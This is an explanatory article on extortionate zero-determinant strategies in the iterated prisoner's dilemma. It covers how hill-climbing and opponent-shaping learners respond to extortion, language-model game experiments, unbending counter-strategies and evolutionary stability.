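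Against an extortioner, Y's final strategy can be any of the equivalent best replies (1, 1, q3, q4) described earlier, not just Always Cooperate. If X always cooperates after mutual cooperation (CC), as a generous X does, only Y's probability of cooperating after CC has to reach 1.

The theorem assumes that Y keeps adjusting its strategy until it can improve no further, and that it judges each strategy by its long-run average payoff. A learner who judges too early can wrongly conclude that Always Defect earns more than Always Cooperate. Suppose X is the slow extortioner with χ = 3 and φ = 1/260, which usually repeats its own last move, and it opens with cooperation. Over the first ten rounds, Always Defect earns Y about 4.2 points per round and Always Cooperate about 2.8. In the long run, Always Defect earns 1 and Always Cooperate 1.91. Y can avoid this mistake by testing each strategy for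 a few hundred rounds, and X can help by choosing a larger φ.

### Learning in games that can end

In a game that continues with probability δ after each round, Y's opening move affects its payoff, so Y has a fifth probability to adjust, that of cooperating in the first round. Miyagawa and colleagues' result that a learning Y ends up always cooperating still holds for every δ at which X can force a rising line, under the same condition on S + T.

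The fifth probability, Y's chance of opening with cooperation, complicates the proof because raising it sometimes lowers Y's payoff, while raising any of the four reply probabilities never does. Miyagawa and colleagues therefore first follow the reply probabilities, which rise whatever the opening move is. Once those stop rising, opening with cooperation also increases Y's payoff. In one of their simulations, Y's chance of opening with cooperation fell at first and later rose to 1.

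How long the climb takes varies a great deal. With the payoffs 1, −0.5, 1.5, 0, Miyagawa and colleagues simulated two games in which X opened with defection:

| δ | X's strategy | χ | Y's average if it always cooperates | Steps Y took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | (0.75, 0.25, 0.5, 0) | 2.4 | 0.49 | 247 |
| 0.34 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 133 | 0.01 | 9,841 |

Always Defect earns Y 0 in both games. In the second row, X defects first and then plays Tit for Tat. In an endless game, this strategy would force both players' average payoffs to be equal, but here the game lasts 1.5 rounds on average, and X's head start makes it an extremely harsh extortioner. Y can gain only a hundredth of a point by cooperating, so its payoff barely changes with its strategy. Y still reached the maximum payoff, starting from a different random strategy in each game.

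### False peaks when the payoff conditions fail

Outside the range from 2P to 2R, lower peaks can appear. They are easiest to see if Y cooperates with the same chance in every round and can change only that chance. The table gives Y's average against an extortioner with χ = 2:

| Y's chance of cooperating | Payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1 | Payoffs 4, 0, 5, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 2.94 |
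| 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.74 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.02 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 3.56 |

In the standard game, Y's payoff keeps rising as Y cooperates more. In the other game, S + T is 5 and 2P is 6, and Y's payoff falls until Y cooperates about 24% of the time. A Y who starts below that point gains by cooperating less and ends at mutual defection, although always cooperating would give Y 0.56 more.

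Mirani and McAvoy studied learners who can change all four probabilities. At each step, Y moves its probabilities a short distance in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, then resets any that have left the range from 0 to 1. It stops when its payoff no longer changes noticeably. They drew the starting strategies at random, with extra weight on probabilities near 0 and 1.

For each of three games, they let Y climb from 100 starting points against each of 100 fixed strategies of X. These strategies force lines through (P, P), with χ running from 1 to 20 and five values of φ for each χ. The last column covers only the strategies against which Y's climbs ended at more than one payoff:

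| Payoffs | Position of S + T | Strategies of X with more than one end point | Average share of climbs that ended too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 7, 0 | above 2R | 71 of 100 | 8% |
| 3, −1, 9, 0 | above 2R | 78 of 100 | 15% |
| 4, 0, 5, 3 | below 2P | 100 of 100 | 15% |

In the third game, the climbs that stopped short of the best end point all ended at mutual defection. In all three games the best end point was the most common one, so X would usually get what it wanted.

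Mirani and McAvoy also let Y climb from 100,000 starting points against the fair strategy (1, 0.12, 0.88, 0) from the earlier example with payoffs 2, −1, 7, 0. Of these climbs, 84,247 reached 2.79, the payoff from alternating. The rest ended at 2.67 or 2. Y gets 2.67 by defecting only after mutual cooperation, because CC, CD and DC then each make up a third of the rounds.

Climbs end at a payoff of 2 when Y's chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation reaches 1. This X also always cooperates after mutual cooperation, so both players keep cooperating, and Y's other three probabilities stop changing because they no longer affect its payoff. Whether defecting would now benefit Y depends on what Y would do next. If Y would keep defecting, a single defection eventually leads to permanent mutual defection. If Y would return to cooperating, it gains 5 points at once and loses 3 later. So if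 Y's other probabilities stopped at values that make defection harmful, Y can't find the better strategy through small changes.

### False peaks in the standard game

With the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1, the theorem's guarantee covers X only if X forces a rising line. Mirani and McAvoy drew 1,000 memory-one strategies for X at random and found that a minority of them led learners to more than one end point. In some of these cases, learners reached the worst end point most often.

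One such X plays (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), so it almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation and rarely otherwise. If Y always cooperates, Y earns 2.57 and X earns 3.29. If Y always defects, Y earns 1.06 and X earns 0.99. Yet about 61% of climbs ended at Always Defect.

The reason is that if Y cooperates with the same chance in every round, it must do so about 97% of the time to score higher than it would with Always Defect. If a learner starts below about 79%, each small increase in cooperation lowers its payoff against this X, whereas against an extortioner each increase would raise it.

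Against another X, who plays (0.86, 0, 0.225, 0.252), the climbs ended in three places:

| Y's final strategy | Y's average | X's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 1.81 | 0.80 |
| Always Cooperate | 1.85 | 3.77 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 1.87 | 2.83 |

Always Defect was again the most common endpoint, at about 44%. Y loses almost nothing by stopping there, but X's average payoff depends heavily on where Y started.

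### Does randomness help?

A learner that sometimes takes larger, random steps might escape a local optimum. Mirani and McAvoy tested this with a Y that picks a random strategy near its current one and switches if the new one scores higher. They used 100 strategies of X against which Y's learning had ended at several different points, and widened the neighbourhood in nine increments, from 0.01 either side of each probability to 0.5. About 49% of these increments raised Y's average score, 16% lowered it, and the rest made no difference. Larger steps helped more often than they hurt, but Y can't rely on them against a particular X.

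Learning worked better in a second test, where Y followed the slope as before but had a small chance in each round of making the opposite of its intended move. Mirani and McAvoy ran 500 climbs against each of 1,000 strategies of X in each of three games, with payoffs 2, −1, 7, 0; 3, 0, 5, 1; and 4, 0, 5, 3. Every climb reached the highest payoff available to Y, to two decimal places.

Mistakes help Y learn to always cooperate because they keep all four outcomes occurring, so each of Y's cooperation probabilities continues to affect its score. Suppose X cooperates almost only after mutual cooperation, and Y makes a mistake in one round out of a thousand. Even a Y who intends to defect now reaches CC occasionally and learns to cooperate there. A stretch of CC then lasts about 250 rounds and earns Y 2 points per round more than mutual defection, or roughly 500 extra points in all. After DD,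 X cooperates with probability 0.015, so Y has that chance of starting such a stretch by cooperating. Cooperating after DD therefore gains Y about 7.5 points on average and loses it about 1.

The improvement can take a long time. In one example Mirani and McAvoy give for this X, Y first approaches the bad end point, much as it would without mistakes, and stays near it for many steps before escaping.

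### When both players learn

So far X has kept its strategy fixed. Suppose X also adjusts its strategy step by step to raise its own payoff. Each player then treats the other's current strategy as fixed, even though each step by one player changes the payoffs the other would get from its possible strategies. The usual result is mutual defection. Artificial intelligence researchers call players of this kind naive learners.

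Opponent shaping is a way out of this trap. An agent that shapes its opponent chooses its strategy partly for its effect on what the opponent will learn. A fixed extortioner does this crudely, since its strategy makes a hill-climbing Y learn to cooperate. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which calculates how the opponent will learn. A naive learner makes the small change that would raise its payoff against the opponent's present strategy. LOLA first calculates the step that a naive opponent would take next, then makes the change that would raise its own payoff after that step. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised when LOLA agents rediscovered Tit for Tat.

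LOLA looks only one step ahead and requires the opponent's payoffs and learning rule. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both limits with a method called M-FOS, which treats each repeated game as a single move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the opponent updates its strategy by its own learning rule, and M-FOS chooses a new strategy. Over many runs, M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequence of strategies earns it the highest total payoff over 100 updates.

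Lu and colleagues used the payoffs −1, −3, 0, −2. Adding 3 to each gives 2, 0, 3, 1, so this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which S + T lies between 2P and 2R. Mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. The table shows the averages when different learners train against each other:

| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
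| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Two naive learners end up close to mutual defection. Against a naive learner, M-FOS earns far more than mutual cooperation would give, and the learner gets even less than −2, the mutual-defection payoff. A good reply to any fixed strategy of X would get at least −2. M-FOS can push the learner lower because it keeps changing its strategy while the learner improves only gradually. It plays Tit for Tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between an extortion-like strategy and one that mostly defects, switching before the learner has adjusted.

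M-FOS found extortion-like play against a simple learner, but only as one phase of a cycle. It came closer to a true extortioner against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next strategy and calculates a nearly optimal reply. The pairs of payoffs then lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, which averaged −0.71. If the opponent had cooperated in every round, it would have averaged −1.58, which corresponds to an extortion factor of about 3. Since this opponent always replies well, M-FOS gains nothing by switching strategies and does best by extorting.

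Some of these results depend on how M-FOS learns. Lu and colleagues trained it with two methods and reported the better score in each case. One method was a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful candidates. M-FOS trained this way scored −0.73 against LOLA, which scored −2.09. With the other method, the two scored −1.03 and −1.02, which is practically mutual cooperation.

Two M-FOS agents cooperate with each other, largely by playing Tit for Tat, if they are trained in stages. Each trains at first only against naive learners, and then copies of itself gradually replace them. Lu and colleagues expected that without this schedule, the outcome would depend heavily on the starting strategies.

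### Agents that adapt within a game

A naive learner changes its strategy between games. An agent with a long memory can also adapt during a game, by inferring the best reply from the opponent's moves. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether such an agent can be extorted, and what happens when two of them play each other. Their agents are small neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round game with the payoffs 1, −1, 2, 0.

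They analyzed the process in three stages, using two training methods. One is a standard form of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards. The other is their own method, in which the agent predicts how the game will continue, simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts toward the moves that turn out better.

1. **Learning to adapt.** An agent played against memory-one strategies whose probabilities Weis and colleagues drew at random. It learned to find a good reply to each of them within a single game.
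2. **Learning to extort.** Weis and colleagues froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into unfair cooperation. It averaged about 0.9 per round with their method and about 1.25 with the standard one.
3. **Extortioner against extortioner.** Two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both became more cooperative within games and over the course of training.

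The frozen agent in stage 2 is in the same position as Y, because it adjusts to whatever it faces and its opponent takes advantage of this. Mutual cooperation would have given each player 1, so the first extortioner's 0.9 was a larger share of a smaller total. The second extortioner received more than 1. Its opponent would have averaged 0.5 by always cooperating. Weis and colleagues note that this agent's play looked irregular, more like a complicated trick against one particular opponent than a regular extortionate strategy.

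Weis and colleagues then combined the stages. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against random memory-one strategies, without being told which was which. With both training methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Early in training, they tried to extort each other in the first rounds of a game and cooperated more in later rounds.

Weis and colleagues' agents ended up defecting against each other when they were told whom they were facing, and also when they trained only against each other, without the random strategies. If an agent already knows who its opponent is, it has little to work out during the game, so the opponent has little to influence. On this account, the agents cooperate because they are open to extortion.

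With the standard training method, some pairs that cooperated in stage 3 later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random numbers used in training. Weis and colleagues suggest that larger AI models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since these also adapt to what they read, but the experiments covered only small networks.

Mutual adaptation can also destroy cooperation. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) examines agents that try to infer each other's intentions when moves sometimes go wrong. If one agent mistakes an accident for hostility and retaliates, the other correctly sees hostility and retaliates in turn, which can lead to lasting conflict. Against a fixed Tit for Tat player, the same accident disrupts cooperation only temporarily, because that player's strategy doesn't change in response to what the agent believes.

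### Language models

Language models can also adapt within a game, because their input includes the earlier rounds. Researchers have tested them against well-known fixed strategies such as Tit for Tat, but the results are only indirect evidence about extortion.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran evolutionary tournaments between such strategies and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even among hostile opponents, which hurt them badly. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected. The models' nearly 32,000 written explanations of their moves include reasoning about how long the game might last and what strategy the opponent was probably using, and Payne and Alloui-Cros show that this reasoning affected the models' choices.

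A model that cooperates out of habit would do well against an extortioner, because cooperating is the best reply. The same model would earn 0 against Always Defect, where defecting would earn 1. An experimenter would have to compare a model's play against both opponents to find out whether it has learned to cooperate with an extortioner.

Experiments with only deterministic opponents can't test extortion, because an extortioner has to randomise. The extortion formula requires it to defect after some, but not all, rounds of mutual cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), for example, the models played ten rounds against deterministic strategies.

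The experimenters also told the models that there would be ten rounds, which changes the best reply. Against the extortioner (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), Y should now cooperate in the first eight rounds and defect in the last two. With two rounds left, the immediate gain from defecting outweighs the loss of X's future cooperation. A model that defected only in the last two rounds would be playing perfectly, but its cooperation rate would be only 80%.

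How a tournament keeps score also matters. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) matched language models against classical strategies, repeated each pairing 20 times, and tracked the models' wins and their lead over their opponents. By those measures, always cooperating looks like the worst reply to an extortioner, even though it is the best. With χ = 3, a Y who always cooperates falls 1.82 points further behind X in every round, whereas a Y who always defects stays level with X but earns about half as much.

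*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) offers a more direct way to see what a model has learned. The researchers had a reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, play against a fixed opponent. After each sentence of its written reasoning, they estimated the probability the model assigned to the opponent always cooperating and the probability that the model would defect. In a game against an extortioner, these estimates could distinguish a model that cooperates because it has inferred how the extortioner responds from one that would cooperate with anybody.

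## Is extortion met by full cooperation a stable outcome?

Extortion met by full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Always cooperating is Y's best reply to the extortioner X, but X can do better by changing strategy. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1, X with χ = 3 averages 3.73 against this Y and could average 5 by defecting in every round. If X switches to constant defection, Y gets 0 per round until it defects too, and then both get 1.

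The next table shows the row player's average payoff against the column player for four strategies. The generous strategy here is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). A player who uses it falls short of 3 by twice as much as the other player does.

| | Always Defect | Extortioner (χ = 3) | Generous (factor 2) | Always Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Defect** | 1 | 1 | 1.89 | 5 |
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 1 | 2.20 | 3.73 |
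| **Generous** | 0.78 | 1.40 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 0 | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |

The highest number in each column marks the best reply among the four strategies. Always Cooperate is the best reply to the extortioner, but the best reply to Always Cooperate is Always Defect, so the extortioner and Always Cooperate are not a stable pair. Two players who always defect are a stable pair, and so are two generous players, because nobody can average more than 3 against a generous player.

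### Holding X to its terms

If Y remembers only the last round, it can't deter X from switching from extortion to constant defection. Every memory-one best reply to an extortioner keeps cooperating after rounds in which it cooperated and X defected, so an X who always defects can earn 5 per round forever.

Y can make this outcome stable by keeping count of X's defections. Suppose Y cooperates as long as X's share of defections so far is no higher than 4/11 plus a small margin that slowly shrinks to zero. The extortioner defects in 4/11 of the rounds in the long run, so Y always cooperates, apart from a few early rounds when chance pushes X's share over the limit, and averages 1.91, the most it can get. X can't average more than 3.73, because Y stops cooperating whenever X's share of defections exceeds the limit. The two strategies are now best replies to each other, as the folk theorem leads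 us to expect for any pair of averages above (1, 1).

But Y's threat now keeps X from changing strategy, and Y could set the limit lower. With a limit of zero instead of 4/11, X's best reply is to cooperate in practically every round, and both average 3. So extortion can be part of an equilibrium, but nothing in the game favours that equilibrium over a fairer one.

### When both players extort

Y can use an extortionate strategy too. If both use χ = 3, X's gain above 1 must be three times Y's, and Y's must be three times X's. Both gains must therefore be zero, so each player averages 1. Two such players who start with mutual cooperation reach mutual defection after about seven rounds on average, and neither ever cooperates again.

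If the players could choose only between extorting and always cooperating, they would be playing a game of chicken. A player who extorts a cooperator gets 3.73 and the cooperator gets 1.91, while two cooperators get 3 each and two extortioners get 1 each, so each player wants the other to give in. The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin expected this in a 2012 commentary on Press and Dyson's paper. They wrote that if both players realise they can influence each other, each will at first try to extort and both will get a low payoff. *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023) quotes this passage.

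### The ultimatum

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of Y. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff without considering X. A player with a theory of mind believes that X has its own strategy and can change it in response to what Y does. For the second player, the repeated game becomes an ultimatum game in which X proposes a 3:1 split of the gains.

If Y refuses by always defecting, Y loses 0.91 per round and X loses 2.73. Y does this hoping that X will lower χ. Press and Dyson advise X to leave its strategy running if Y is an evolutionary player. If Y has a theory of mind, they advise X to keep watching for signs of refusal, in which case X may have to lower χ, perhaps to 1.

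The proof that Y should always cooperate assumes that X plays a fixed extortionate strategy, so it doesn't apply to an X who may lower χ. Suppose X extorts with χ = 3 but switches to Tit for Tat after 20 straight defections by Y. X's overall strategy then has a long memory, and Y's best reply is to defect 20 times and then cooperate, which earns Y 3 per round in the long run. Y should still always cooperate with an X who will never switch, but Y can't tell the two opponents apart by watching, because they play identically until the switch.

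In an endless game, holding out for 20 rounds doesn't change Y's average payoff, so Y loses nothing by trying. In a game that continues with probability 0.99 after each round, trying is worthwhile if Y thinks the chance that X will give in is above about 19%. X would like Y to believe that it will never give in, whether or not that is true.

Unlike in the ultimatum game, a refusal in the repeated game can also be partial or temporary. Y can cooperate in only some rounds, which lowers both players' payoffs along the extortion line without taking them to the bottom, and it can accept X's terms later.

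### A refusal that X can't wait out

Y can also do what X did, which is to choose a strategy and stick to it. Suppose Y fixes the generous strategy from the table. Y's strategy forces its own shortfall below 3 to be twice X's, and X's strategy forces its own gain above 1 to be three times Y's:

- 3 − Y's average = 2 × (3 − X's average)
- X's average − 1 = 3 × (Y's average − 1)

The two lines cross where X averages 2.2 and Y averages 1.4. Compared with always cooperating, Y gives up 0.51 per round and costs X 1.53. For any χ, X averages 2 + 1/(2χ − 1):

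| χ | X against Always Cooperate | X against the generous Y | The generous Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

X gains by raising χ against Always Cooperate but loses by raising it against the generous Y. On a graph of the two payoffs, raising χ turns X's line about the point (1, 1) while Y's line stays fixed, so the point where they cross moves down Y's line and both players' payoffs fall. An X who only wants a high payoff would reduce χ to 1 and receive 3.

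This works only if X adapts. If X's χ = 3 is fixed, the generous Y gives up half a point per round. If both strategies are fixed, both players do worse than if either had given in. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which people often accepted such losses.

### Unbending strategies

Chen and Fu searched for all the memory-one strategies that have this effect on extortioners. They define a strategy of Y as unbending if it meets two conditions:

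1. X's average payoff does not depend on φ, the hidden parameter that sets how strongly X reacts from round to round.
2. X's average payoff falls whenever χ rises.

Chen and Fu include the first condition because X can also raise its payoff by changing φ. Against most opponents, X could set φ to its lowest or highest allowed value to make up for a loss from χ.

They find four classes of strategies that cancel out φ. In the notation (q1, q2, q3, q4), q2 is Y's chance of cooperating after X exploited Y, and q3 is Y's chance of cooperating after Y exploited X.

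| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | q1 = 1, q3 = 0 | Gambler, (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.1205) |
| B | q2 = q3 = 0, only if S + T is below 2P | |
| C | q1 = q2 = q3 | "Willing", (1, 1, 1, 0), with rare mistakes |
| D | q4 is fixed by the other three | Generous strategies |

Membership in a class guarantees only the first condition. The second narrows each class further.

**Gambler** comes from an earlier computer search for strategies that score well with the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates about half the time after X exploits it, and never cooperates right after exploiting X. An extortioner averages 1.99 against it with χ = 2, 1.91 with χ = 3 and 1.84 with χ = 10. As χ approaches 1, X's average approaches 3. Y gets 1.30 when χ = 3, so Gambler loses slightly more than the generous strategy does by not always cooperating, and it also lowers X's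 score more.

The strategy Willing defects only after mutual defection. If Y plays it without mistakes, Y never defects against an extortioner, and X gets its full 3.73. But if Y accidentally defects when X also defects, both keep defecting until Y cooperates by accident, because X never cooperates after mutual defection. This happens more often the more X defects. When mistakes are rare, X loses more from greed than it gains if accidental defections are more common than accidental acts of cooperation after mutual defection.

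**Class D** includes every zero-determinant strategy with a baseline K above P and a factor above 1, because any such strategy of Y fixes a rising line of payoffs, and X moves down that line to its crossing with X's own line as χ increases. As χ approaches 1, both players' payoffs approach K. If Y chooses K = 2, Y can therefore teach X to be fair, but each will earn only 2. Equalizers are on the border of the class because they give X the same payoff whatever χ is.

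Like extortioners, players who use unbending strategies could do better by switching strategy if their opponent won't, as Chen and Fu acknowledge. They also point out that Y may not recognise extortion from the few rounds it has seen, and that even if it does, it may stop resisting because giving in yields a higher payoff.

### Does Win-Stay, Lose-Shift qualify?

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), belongs to class A, so φ doesn't affect the average payoffs against it. Whether it is unbending depends on the payoffs. With the standard values (R, S, T, P) = (3, 0, 5, 1), an extortioner averages 2(4χ + 1)/(3χ + 2) against it. This rises from 2 when χ is close to 1 to 2.36 at χ = 3, and approaches 2.67 for very large χ, while Y's average falls from 2 toward 1. Because the extortioner earns more by raising χ, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is not unbending in the standard game.

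Mutual cooperation doesn't last between these two players, as the earlier comparison of replies showed, so X never loses mutual cooperation by raising χ. A higher χ only makes X cooperate less often after being exploited, relative to how often it cooperates after exploiting Y. The same is true of any class A strategy with q2 = 0. To be unbending in the standard game, a strategy in this class must sometimes cooperate after X exploits it, since this is the only way back to mutual cooperation, which X could then lose by raising χ.

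With payoffs 1, −3, 2, 0, where S + T is below 2P, the result reverses. X's average payoff is −5χ/(7χ + 8), which falls from −0.45 at χ = 2 to −0.64 at χ = 10, while Y's rises from −0.23 to −0.06. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is therefore unbending. Chen and Fu emphasise that the more X demands, the further it falls behind Y.

But this definition covers only an X who chooses among extortionate strategies. An unbending strategy can punish extortion and still be exploited by an X who always defects. In the same game, such an X averages 1 against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, the same as under mutual cooperation, while Y averages −1.5.

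### Teaching X to cooperate

Chen and Fu also let X learn with a wider choice of strategies. In a donation game with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, X can adjust its probability of cooperating after Y cooperates and its probability of cooperating after Y defects. X changes these probabilities to increase its payoff while Y keeps its unbending strategy.

If Y plays a strategy from class D, X's probability of cooperating after Y cooperates always rises to 1. If Y's baseline K is below R, X also comes to cooperate after Y defects. If K = R, the players reach mutual cooperation first, after which X's response to defection no longer affects the outcome.

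Class A leads X to cooperate less reliably. Against some of its strategies, X ends up either cooperating or always defecting, depending on where it started, and only a subset leads every X to cooperate. If the ratio of benefit to cost is above about 1.62, the golden ratio, X earns the most by cooperating against any unbending strategy in the class, but it can still settle at a local maximum with a lower payoff.

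When both players learn, the outcome depends on who learns faster. Chen and Fu vary the two learning speeds between one extreme, where Y is fixed and teaches X, and the other, where X is fixed, as in Press and Dyson. They find that Y can still bring about fairness while learning quickly, as long as it stays somewhat unbending.

### Extortioners among their own kind

In a population, a strategy also has to do well against copies of itself. Evolutionary game theorists typically assume that everybody plays everybody else and that strategies with higher average payoffs spread through reproduction or imitation. As extortion spreads, extortioners therefore meet each other more often, and they get only P from each of those games.

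Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, compared an extortioner with four familiar strategies in the donation game. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and χ = 2, their formulas give:

| Strategy | Its payoff against the extortioner | The extortioner's payoff against it | Its payoff against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
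| Tit for Tat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 0.42 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Always Cooperate | 1.14 | 2.29 | 2 |
| Extortioner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An extortioner never scores less than its opponent in a match, but in a large population Win-Stay, Lose-Shift always earns more than the extortioner does. Against an extortioner, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift gets 0.42 and another extortioner gets 0, while against a Win-Stay, Lose-Shift player, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift gets 2 and an extortioner gets 0.84.

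Extortioners and unconditional cooperators can coexist, because each earns more than the other when it is rare. With these payoffs, they balance at one extortioner to four cooperators, and both average 1.83. A defector would average 2.40 in this mixture and a player using Win-Stay, Lose-Shift 2.08, so either could invade. Hilbe and colleagues write that Tit for Tat can invade as well, but by their payoffs it would average only 1.60. None of the equilibria among these five strategies includes an extortioner.

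Adami and Hintze prove in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) that an extortioner with a finite χ is never evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare newcomers can't do better than the residents. Extortioners get P from one another, and a newcomer who cooperates with them gets more than P.

Their simulations use equalizers, which do somewhat better against themselves than extortioners do. One equalizer, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), fixes every opponent's average payoff at 2 when the game's payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1. It beats Win-Stay, Lose-Shift 2.45 to 2, but two players using Win-Stay, Lose-Shift earn 3 each against each other. In simulated populations of 1,024 players, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift drove out the equalizer whether the equalizer started at 40% or 60% of the population.

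Adami and Hintze also seeded a population with the same equalizer and let strategies mutate. The population evolved toward a forgiving cooperator, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42), even though that strategy would have died out against the equalizer without mutation. Most mutants of an equalizer are no longer equalizers, and the equalizer generally does badly against mutants that defect.

A player could avoid the low payoff it gets against its own kind by recognising them. If the equalizer carries a visible tag and cooperates with others who have it, it drives out Always Defect once it makes up more than 20% of the population. If its rivals also learn to recognise their own kind, and defect against tagged players, it must make up more than 69%. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because rivals can fake the tag.

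### Small populations

Players don't play against themselves, which makes a large difference in a small population. With only two players, each plays only the other, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. An extortioner can't get the lower payoff as long as S + T is at least 2P.

Hilbe and colleagues show how population size can reverse the result with an extreme extortioner, χ = 100. It gets 1.13 against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which gets 0.01 in return. Suppose 40% of the players use Win-Stay, Lose-Shift:

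| Population | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift averages | The extortioner averages |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Five players | 0.51 | 0.57 |

In the group of five, only one of the four opponents of each Win-Stay, Lose-Shift player uses the same strategy, so extortioners make up a larger share of its opponents than of the population. In general, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift earns more than the extortioner in every mixture if the population has more than 1 + χ members.

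The same number appears when extortioners face slightly more generous mutants. Suppose one member of a population of N extortioners, all with the same χ, raises its baseline slightly above P. The mutant gains 1/χ as much per match as its opponent, but it gains in all N − 1 of its matches, while each extortioner gains only in its one match against the mutant. The mutant comes out ahead if 1/χ > 1/(N − 1), or N > χ + 1. Extortioners with χ = 3 can resist this mutant in groups of up to four, and those with χ = 100 in groups of up to 101. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe and colleagues conclude that extortioners can last in a finite population only if they are demanding enough.

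Chen and Fu calculate that, with the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1, selection can favour Gambler over an extortioner with χ = 2 in any population of three or more players, an even lower minimum.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also let mutants use any memory-one strategy. At each step a random mutant either took over the population or disappeared, and the researchers measured how much time the population spent near extortionate strategies compared with what chance would produce. Selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten players in the donation game, and up to about 20 with the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1. In donation-game populations of more than 20, players used something close to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift over 98% of the time, although such strategies make up only about 2% of all possible strategies.

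### Two separate populations

If X and Y come from different populations, such as buyers and sellers or animals and the microbes living inside them, extortioners never play each other. Extortion could then spread in one population while the other learns to cooperate. This outcome would still not be stable, because extortioners facing unconditional cooperators would gain by defecting every time.

A difference in how fast the two sides evolve can stabilise extortion. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 40 hosts, each with its own 20 microbes, playing a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. All hosts and microbes started out cooperating.

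When both species evolved at the same speed, both ended up always defecting. When the microbes evolved 200 times faster, they first gained by exploiting their hosts. The hosts then evolved toward extortion, and the microbes adapted to each host by cooperating. The hosts ended up averaging more than the 2 that mutual cooperation would have given them, while the microbes got close to 0. The hosts' gain was more than ten times that of the microbes.

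The slow species is in X's position. A host that always defects loses its microbes' cooperation, because they evolve to defect before the host has finished reproducing. The host's payoff from each strategy is therefore its payoff against microbes that have already evolved their best reply, and by that measure extortion beats both constant defection and unconditional cooperation. The slower species does better in the long run. Biologists call this the Red King effect, in contrast to the Red Queen effect, in which the faster species gains the advantage.

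Evolving slowly isn't an advantage in every game. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* examines a game between two species in which groups share a benefit and one species evolves eight times faster than the other. The faster species gets the larger share unless players also receive a reward above a certain size. The hosts in the extortion model gain from evolving slowly only because their strategies also respond to what the microbes do.

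### From extortion to generosity

Extortion doesn't last, but it can help a population leave mutual defection. In the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a few players using Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can't invade a population of defectors. They cooperate in every second round against a defector, averaging −0.5 per round, and do better than the defectors only if they make up more than half of the population.

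Extortioners can enter a population of defectors by chance, since they and the defectors all earn 0. Once extortioners are common, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can spread, because it earns 0.42 against an extortioner with χ = 2, while extortioners earn 0 against each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund therefore call extortioners catalysts of cooperation. Tit for Tat is a slightly better catalyst.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* tests this by removing extortioners and strategies close to them from the simulation. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and cooperation became almost impossible to reach in large populations. Players in that model choose a baseline and the slope of the line they force. In a very large population, the baseline rises whenever the slope is positive, so a population of extortioners gradually evolves toward generous strategies with a baseline of R.

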